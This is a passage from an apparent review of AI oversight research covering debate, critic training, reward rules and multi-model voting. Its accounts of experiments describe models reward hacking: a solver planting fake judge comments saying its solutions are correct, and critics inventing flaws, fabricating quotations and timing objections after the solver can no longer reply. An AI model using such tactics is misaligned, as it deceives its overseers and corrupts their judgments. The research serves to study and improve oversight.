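The experiments on factual claims don't test whether debate helps when experts are wrong, because they count an answer as right if it matches what experts have established. Rahman and colleagues' labels came from scientific papers, and the debaters had sources to cite. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, though they didn't ask specialists to check them. In both cases the literature supported the true side, so a judge who became more accurate was moving toward expert opinion. When experts are wrong, most of the literature supports the false side, and debate might strengthen the judge's error.

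### Letting the models settle it

Debaters normally have to defend their answer to the end, even if the opponent's argument persuades them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them switch answers. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, the models tried to identify the premise or step that caused the disagreement, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

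With this method, the judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 57.0% after reading two independent cases and 49.2% after a debate, which is about chance for two answers. The method's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges. With one of the two pairs of models, debate did slightly better when the judge was stronger.

However, the judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreements. On about a third of the questions, the model that had been right switched to the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap." Someone who knew which model in each pair was better and always used its answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judge.

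The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth. If they are, collaboration may be a good way to settle ordinary disagreements. But it does little to protect a correct minority answer, which is lost as soon as the model defending it concedes.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, debate could let a judge of limited ability settle many problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone. But they assumed that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a real debater often can't, a difficulty known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

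Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 99 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. The opponent can tell the judge that the conclusion is wrong but can't show which step fails, and the dishonest debater may not know either. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 1% chance of finding the error. If judges accept any argument that nobody has refuted, flawed arguments like this one will win, but if they reject all such arguments, they will also reject true claims that need long arguments.

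A judge can at least avoid being confidently wrong. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave probabilities, so they could stay near 50% when they learned nothing from a debate. But a debater defending a false claim can then keep the judge near 50% by making the argument complicated enough.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to identify which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The prover's argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator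 can win on average with a similar amount of computation.

The price is that the method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims for further debate. When the claims are small enough, a person judges one directly.

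In one of their examples, everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that a share *s* of the papers do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least *s* − ½ of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as support, his chance of finding one of her errors is at least

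(*s* − ½) / *s* = 1 − 1/(2*s*)

Bob's chance of picking a bad paper is 25% if Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support her, and about 44% if she says 90%. But if she says 50 out of 99, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and Bob has only a 2% chance of picking it. Under the new rules, he can object that her case is too sensitive, and she loses without anyone checking the papers.

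Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *ρ*, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers and 99 for an argument with 99 steps that must all hold. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/*ρ* at each level of the debate, so it is at least 1/*ρ*^*d* after *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 200 times would give about a 96% chance of exposing a false claim. With *ρ* = 99 and the same three levels, the chance in a single debate could be as low as about one in a million.

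The new rules cover the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but offer stronger guarantees. They work for each question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if the only way to use human judgment is to ask people questions and record their answers. Debate is therefore likely to remain unable to lead a judge to true claims that only very sensitive arguments can support.

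This rule can help a dissenter as well as hurt one. If the case for a prevailing view depends on a narrow majority of studies or a very long chain of reasoning, an opponent can defeat it by showing how sensitive that case is to small changes. This would be a good reason to hold the view less firmly, though it would not show that the view is false.

These proofs also assume that people answer the smallest questions correctly. This may be reasonable for a judge who doubts only the conclusion. A parent who is sure that sugar makes children hyperactive can still confirm that the researchers in a particular trial didn't know which children had received sugar. But if the parent also believes that scientists routinely fake such trials, the debate will end on a question that the parent gets wrong, and the proofs no longer guarantee that the truth will win.

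## How can a critic be paid for real flaws and not for invented ones?

A developer can reward a critic when its verdict on an answer is correct, so that it loses reward by disputing a correct answer. This only works if someone can find out which answers are correct. Otherwise the reward has to come from a judge, and a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer tends to invent flaws the judge will believe. In one experiment, strict word limits mostly prevented this. Critics have helped most when the judge checked their objections.

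### What the payment encourages

A critic that objects to another model's answer is disagreeing with that model, and if it invents the flaw, it is also confabulating. In debate training, the solver usually earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer, and the critic earns one when the judge rejects it. So the critic also gains from objecting to correct answers if the judge sometimes accepts its objections.

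Suppose the judge always agrees with the critic when the critic is right about an answer, and agrees 30% of the time when the critic is wrong. The table shows the critic's average reward under two rules for awarding it one point.

| Answer | What the critic does | Paid when the judge rejects | Paid when its verdict proves correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Points out the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Approves | 0.70 | 0 |
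| Correct | Invents a flaw | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correct | Approves | 0 | 1 |

Under the first rule, objecting earns 0.30 more than approving, whether the answer is wrong or correct. The critic does best by objecting to everything and has no reason to find out which answers are wrong. (The two differences are equal because this judge is equally easy to fool in both directions, but the critic gains from disputing correct answers whenever it can fool the judge at all.)

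Under the second rule, a critic that assigns probability *p* to an answer being wrong has an expected reward of *p* if it objects and 1 − *p* if it approves. It should therefore object only when *p* is above one half, no matter how easily the judge is misled.

This rule can make a critic object too rarely. If 90% of answers are correct, a critic that approves everything scores 0.90 on average without reading them. The rule also gives a critic no reason to dispute an answer that it considers 40% likely to be wrong. A developer could instead give 3 points for disputing a wrong answer, subtract 1 for disputing a correct one and give 0 for approving. If *p* is the critic's probability that the answer is wrong, it should then object when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) is positive, or when *p* is above 25%. Alternatively, the critic could state *p* and be rewarded according to a proper scoring rule.

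Under any of these rules, a critic that correctly calls an answer wrong is paid the same even if it invents the flaw.

### Planting known flaws

A developer has to know what the flaw is to reward a critic for finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, though the team didn't strictly enforce this requirement.

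The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The team fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes per program. It also reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than they did, though fewer than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

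A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each program, CriticGPT wrote 28 critiques, and a search procedure chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *λ* × number of passages criticized

If criticizing one more passage lowers the reward model's score by 0.2, the procedure prefers the longer critique when *λ* is above 0.2. Raising *λ* therefore finds more bugs but also produces more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process.

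Planting bugs seems to have been important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, perhaps because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. However, planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and a critic trained mostly on faulty code gets little practice at approving good code.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless," most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was therefore useful for rechecking answers already rated "flawless," even though second raters didn't consider the problem that serious in about three-quarters of cases.

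A developer could also plant errors in historical or medical arguments, for example by changing a date or reversing a trial's result. This would train a critic to notice known kinds of error, but it wouldn't provide a reference flaw for a claim that experts wrongly believe, because nobody yet knows where the error is.

### Training one model as solver and critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the first rule in the table. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticize its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged each solution by voting on it eight times. If a share *r* of the votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

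The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. A solver trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but the judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, which matters more. Without one, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic, saying that the solution was correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted more wrong answers. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful because a developer without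 an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic did not become honest. Kenton and colleagues tried two instructions. In the first, they called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and told it to explain the one error that changed the answer or confirm that the solution was correct. In the second, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking instead of approving the solution.

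After training, the critic behaved the same way under both instructions. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to. The first rule in the table rewards this behavior, and telling a critic to be honest does little if it gets more reward for objecting.

Many of the critic's objections were still useful because they identified skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were quibbles, such as a complaint that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but even one vote in eight gave the critic 0.125 points.

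In one debate, the solver correctly found that *x* could be 64 or ¼. The critic falsely claimed that the solver had contradicted itself in handling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

Bluffs worked better when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable and made the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. But the solver's replies also became more manipulative, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

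### Limiting the critic's length

In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic's critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points in proportion to any excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

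A word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A critic can often object to a mathematical solution by pointing to a single line, but a well-grounded case against a common belief may need several studies and an explanation of why they outweigh the others. A 100-word limit could make an honest critic less convincing while still leaving a dishonest one enough room to invent a study.

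Word limits also address only one of a judge's biases. Kenton and colleagues think models trained this way will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested limits of up to 150 words, so a safe limit for longer arguments is unknown.

The researchers also tested whether the critic could do better when its reward depended on the true answers. They kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been inconsistent or tended to keep its initial verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognize many wrong solutions, but persuading a judge that they were wrong was a separate skill.

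### When critics win with invented flaws

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model as solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve a solution in the first and condemn it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply.

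Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in difficulty between the two experiments. The model that Wells and colleagues trained, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems and judge most solutions correctly before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that Kenton and colleagues used still had a lot to learn in both roles.

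This explanation is plausible, because a critic has few real flaws to find when the solver is nearly always right. If the critic is rewarded for rejections, it can then gain mainly by inventing flaws. But Kenton and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and their critic won almost every debate when they set no word limit. The short word limits may therefore explain much of the difference.

In both experiments, the solver improved even though the critic sometimes misled the judge. A developer who wants only a better solver might accept a critic that sometimes misleads. But the same model plays both roles, so part of its training rewards it for disputing correct answers. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether it then became more likely to contradict users who were right.

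### Letting the critic agree

A developer can avoid rewarding constant objections by rewarding the critic when the judge agrees with it, whether it objects or approves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) described a payoff like this to their critics. The solver and the critic could both win if the answer was correct and the critic agreed with it. The critic would lose if it disputed an answer that the judge found correct, and both could lose if the critic approved a wrong answer.

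In the earlier example, the critic would earn 1 for approving a correct answer or pointing out the flaw in a wrong one, and 0.30 for inventing a flaw in a correct answer or approving a wrong one. Honest verdicts would therefore earn more, even without an answer key. But if the judge accepted whatever the critic told it, every verdict would earn 1, and the critic could approve everything without looking for flaws.

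This payoff can also discourage well-grounded dissent. Suppose an answer repeats a popular misconception, and the judge would believe the true objection only 20% of the time. The critic would earn 0.20 on average for objecting but 1 for approving, because the judge was ready to accept the answer. If the developer rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the answer, objecting would still earn 0.20, but approving would earn nothing. The rule that encourages invented flaws would therefore also encourage a true objection that the judge would probably not believe.

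Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics, so they only described the payoff in the prompt. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as solver and critic and a weaker one as judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. They compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the solver defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

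The researchers measured the judge with an F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For wrong answers, *P* is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and *R* is the share of wrong answers that it rejected. They calculated the same score for correct answers and averaged the two, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The table gives the change in this average, along with error rates calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in debates where it reached a correct verdict.

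| Solver and critic / judge | Change with a critic | Wrong answers the critic approved | Correct answers the critic disputed | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 points | 27% | 5% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 22% | 1% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 51% | 3% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 (not significant) | 53% | 4% | 31% |
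| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 37% | 16% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better without a critic. They consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. Debate therefore helped in three of the five pairs, by about 7 to 16 points.

These critics missed real flaws much more often than they invented flaws, whereas critics in the training experiments eventually objected to almost everything. The critics in this study could agree without penalty, and they had no training that rewarded them for fooling the judge. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

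Invented flaws were more common in programming than in the puzzles. In one case, the critic claimed to trace a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, so it reported a wrong output. When the solver pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Such a trace can convince a judge that doesn't run the program. In the puzzles, a judge can check a false claim against several worked examples.

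### Will the judge check the objection?

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to treat its objections as evidence in themselves.

For example, one programming problem asked for a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The solver's program accepted any sum of at least *n*, the number of nodes, but the minimum is 2*n* − 1. After the critic pointed this out, the judge derived the minimum itself, then tried a three-node tree, for which the program would accept a sum of 4 although the minimum is 5. Without the critic, the same judge had checked only easy cases and approved the program.

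The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed on an input of zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which was false, and approved the program with 99% confidence. So a critic can point out a real flaw and still lose because the judge confabulates.

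Strict instructions to check don't always prevent this. The original prompt instructed the Qwen judge to trace the program itself and to be suspicious of the solver's defense. In some cases where the solver and the critic had both rightly called a program correct, the judge invented a bug and overruled them.

With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these two conditions from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes debate as helping once the judge passes a threshold of capability. But a more capable judge also needs the critic less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the first pair's judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the new judge was better at spotting wrong answers on its own.

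They suggest that developers measure the difference between the critic and the judge on a small set of answers with known verdicts before relying on debate. They also recommend rewarding critics for checks that a judge can carry out, such as running a program on an input that makes it fail, rather than for disagreement in general.

Further argument had no measurable benefit. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the solver's answer and the critic's first assessment. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a reply helped their weakened judge but not their standard one. A single critique is usually enough for grading finished answers, and it takes much less compute. Replies may still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

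### When the answer key contains the flaw

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts works only as well as the method used to check them. For code, that method is usually a set of automatic tests, which can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues checked all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark, using language models and some human review. The initial automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions and faulty tests.

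The description of one task called for a series of random dates, as many as there are days in a given range, with both endpoints included. For January 1 to January 10 that suggests ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic would therefore be rewarded for inventing a bug in a program that returned ten dates and lose its reward for approving the program.

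## When should one dissenting model overrule the majority?

A developer without a reliable answer key can ask several models the same question and use the majority's answer. One dissenting model should overrule that majority only if it is more likely to be right, which is uncommon. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models disagreed with a third, the lone model was right about a quarter of the time. The paper's method identifies some of the cases where the lone model is right but misses most. Larger gains have come from keeping models in a correct minority from switching to the majority's answer before the vote.

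### Why the number of votes can mislead

In the usual setup, each model first answers alone. The models then read each other's answers and reasoning, revise their own over one or more rounds, and vote. Nobody assigns sides, and there is no judge.

The case for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them are right is

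0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If five models are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many models vote.

How much a dissenting model should count depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose seven models, each right 70% of the time, split six to one on a question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the dissenting vote cancels one of the six, and the other five make the odds that the majority is right (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If the six are copies that always answer alike, they count as one vote, and the odds are even.

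Real models fall between these extremes because they learn from much of the same text. Mixing different models seems to help. In *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-8B discussed very hard science questions from GPQA and got 40.0% right. A group of Qwen3-8B, a Llama model and a GLM model got 57.3%, though some of this gain may have come from the other models being better at these questions.

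Discussion can also destroy any independence the models had. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when most models were wrong at the start, discussion ended with every model endorsing the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time in both Qwen and Llama groups. Without communication, the rates were 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity before it.

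### How often models give in

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, November 2025) reports a controlled study in which discussion helped a great deal, even though weaker models rarely abandoned a shared mistake. The study used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Three models assigned a role to every character, argued about one character at a time, revised their answers and voted, with GPT-5 breaking ties.

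The group solved 17% of four-character puzzles before the discussion and 69% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3% to 36%. Individual models also improved, so the gain did not come only from GPT-5's tie-breaking, but the extra rounds also gave every model more time to reason.

Models that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash models corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases, but the smaller Flash-Lite models in one team did so in only 3.6%. Such corrections were rare, but in a regression they contributed more to the group's final accuracy than any other change of position, especially in the larger puzzles.

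In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the effect of a majority's answers without any supporting arguments. They gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly alone. They then showed each model the answers of seven scripted peers. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned first. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which inspired this design, people conformed about 32% of the time.

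A single peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity among Asch's participants to about 5.5%. It did much less for the models. The table shows how often models that answered without reasoning adopted the wrong answer:

| Model size (parameters) | No peer right | 1 of 7 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7–14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
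| 27–72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

In Soffer and colleagues' study, one or two correct peers made little difference to how often small and medium models conformed to the group's wrong answer. Conformity began to drop when the split was still four to three against the right answer, although the paper concludes that these models abandon the wrong answer only once it is outnumbered. With reasoning, small models' conformity fell more gradually as the number of correct peers rose.

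A correct dissenter could even increase conformity. When the prompt described the wrong majority as members of the model's own group and the dissenter as an outsider, conformity was 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. This happened even when the groups were just "Blue" and "Green." Reasoning mostly removed the effect.

If seven peers are competent and independent, a model that disagrees with all of them should usually give in. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so a model that ignored every peer would have had a perfect score. They cite other work in which reasoning made models less willing to accept both wrong and correct majorities. Training against sycophancy had a similar effect when it made models reject good evidence.

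### What remains after a model gives in

A model that changes its answer may still represent the reasoning behind the old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. In their example, a model must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. It first answers Madrid, then three scripted peers say Rome, and nobody mentions Spain. The test is whether the model's hidden state still contains "Spain" if it switches to Rome.

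To find out, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into words the model is poised to produce. They checked how often the original intermediate fact was among the top 100 words, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place or institution. The table gives the difference in percentage points for models that had given in:

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Original fact, earlier answer visible | Original fact, earlier answer hidden |
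|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 25 |

The last column shows that all four models could work out the fact from the question while stating the majority's answer, rather than just reading it back from their earlier answer. Pushing the hidden state toward the original fact sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but had no effect in Gemma or Llama. In Qwen3.5-4B, it restored the answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when the push was toward an unrelated fact.

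Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a fact without believing it. Voting with answers read from the models' hidden states was also no more accurate than voting with their stated answers. In the first round of unscripted discussions among copies of Qwen3.5-4B, the most common stated answer was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the most common hidden-state answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

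When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so seeing that answer evidently helped it hold out. Hiding the answer had the opposite effect on Llama, which gave in on 71% of questions instead of 90%, so a developer would have to test this for each model.

### Minority Sentinel

He, Qiao and colleagues leave the discussion alone and decide afterward whether to overturn the vote. Their system, Minority Sentinel, works as follows:

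1. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer a question separately.
2. They read each other's answers in two further rounds, and each states whether it has changed its position and why.
3. If the final vote is two to one, a program extracts 22 features of the exchange. Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the minority held firm, who offered new arguments and whose reasoning the others endorsed. Four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning and looks for logical gaps and uncritical followers.
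4. A set of decision trees, trained on splits with known answers, estimates the probability that the minority is right.
5. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the minority's answer replaces the majority's.

The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. These are the results of three ways to overturn the vote:

| Who decides | Overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Change in overall accuracy |
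|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

GPT-4o correctly sided with the minority more often than Minority Sentinel did, but it wrongly overturned the majority even more often. He, Qiao and colleagues attribute these errors to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Minority Sentinel's decision trees mostly use patterns in the exchange. Given only the ten features that describe how the models argued, they still reversed the majority correctly 31 times and wrongly 9 times.

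The net gain of 1.7 points, or 30 questions, is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With the best single threshold, the gain fell to 1.1 points. The questions also seem unusually hard, or the scoring unusually strict. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the majority was right only 70.8% of the time, while Wu, Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini alone got 93% of their sample right. A quarter may therefore be a poor estimate of how often lone dissenters are right in general.

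Minority Sentinel did best on GSM8K, where an outnumbered model can point to a specific arithmetic error. It sided with the minority in 11 of the 16 cases where the minority was right, and it never wrongly overruled the majority. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it again made no wrong reversals, but it sided with a correct minority in only 3 of 21 cases.

In six of the nine wrong reversals, a mistaken minority had behaved just like a correct one, for example by holding firm and offering seemingly independent arguments. A model that confidently invents evidence could do the same. These behaviors are useful signals partly because nobody has trained the models to display them, so a developer who rewarded persistence and new arguments would probably get more of both from models that were wrong.

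### DEAR: choosing which answers a model reads

Wu, Song and colleagues intervene earlier, with a system called DEAR. They train two small controllers to manage the discussion, without retraining the debating models, and reward the controllers only when the group's final answer is correct.

After each round, a text encoder measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, DEAR averages the two similarities into a score *e*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. With *V* models, it then assigns model *i* an uncertainty of

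*u*ᵢ = *V* / (*V* + Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose two of three models have a similarity score of 0.9 with each other, and the third has a score of 0.5 with each of them. The third model's uncertainty is 3/4 = 0.75, and the others' is 3/4.4, or about 0.68. The first controller uses such numbers to decide which of the other models' answers each model will read next. The second adjusts how much randomness each model uses in its next reply.

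In one physics example, a model correctly said that a diagram had three loops, while two others misread an exponent and said six. DEAR had the correct model check its work without seeing the others' answers, and made the other two read more than one answer and respond with more randomness. One of those two found the mistake in the next round, and the other followed one round later.

The table compares ordinary discussion with DEAR. Both used three copies of Qwen3-8B, each assigned a different reasoning style. The middle columns show how often a minority model switched to the majority's answer in the next round.

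| Questions | Right minority gave in to a wrong majority (ordinary / DEAR) | Wrong minority adopted a right majority's answer (ordinary / DEAR) | Group accuracy (vote without discussion / ordinary / DEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% / 12.5% | 65.2% / 84.2% | 93.0% / 93.5% / 94.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% / 18.3% | 73.9% / 82.5% | 74.0% / 76.3% / 85.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.5% / 14.2% | 74.5% / 94.5% | 91.0% / 90.0% / 93.3% |
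| TruthfulQA | 41.7% / 18.3% | 79.3% / 86.7% | 74.0% / 68.8% / 80.8% |

DEAR made correct minorities keep their answers more often and mistaken ones give theirs up more often, so it did not simply make models less likely to change their answers. On TruthfulQA, which is especially relevant to popular errors, ordinary discussion did worse than a vote without discussion, and DEAR did considerably better than both. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary discussion did help on TruthfulQA, but DEAR still beat it by 11.5 points.

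It isn't obvious how the controllers can favor correct answers, since they receive only the similarities between answers and the identity of each model. Perhaps sound and faulty reasoning produce different patterns of similarity, or correct minorities benefit from rechecking their work alone. Wu, Song and colleagues don't report how many correct minorities each rate is based on, and on GSM8K there can't have been many.

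Like other methods that rely on an answer key, DEAR can learn to favor a misconception in the key. But its controllers don't need a key for every subject. With GPT-4o-mini, controllers trained only on mathematics raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 72.0% with ordinary discussion to 76.0%, while controllers trained on other science questions reached 83.5%.

A developer can also limit the damage by keeping discussions short. In experiments with 23 small open-weight models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that nearly all the benefit came with the first exchange of answers. By our calculation from the shares in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the final answer was wrong in 54% of discussions that lasted more than one round, but only 18% of those that ended after one. Harder questions probably take longer, so the extra rounds may not have caused the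 errors, but a long disagreement is still a good reason to check the answer another way.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a voting rule that can favor a minority without anyone evaluating its arguments. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

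Suppose we ask a large crowd whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. (The capital is Canberra.) Before recalling anything specific, people consider it 70% likely, because Sydney is the largest city. They also know that 90% of people would say yes if Sydney were the capital, and that 60% would still say yes by mistake if it weren't. The actual vote is 60% yes and 40% no.

By Bayes' rule, someone whose memory suggests "yes" should be 78% sure (0.63/0.81) that Sydney is the capital. They should therefore expect about 83% of the crowd to say yes (0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 60%). Someone whose memory suggests "no" should think there is a 37% chance that Sydney is the capital and expect 71% of the crowd to say yes.

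| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 22% |

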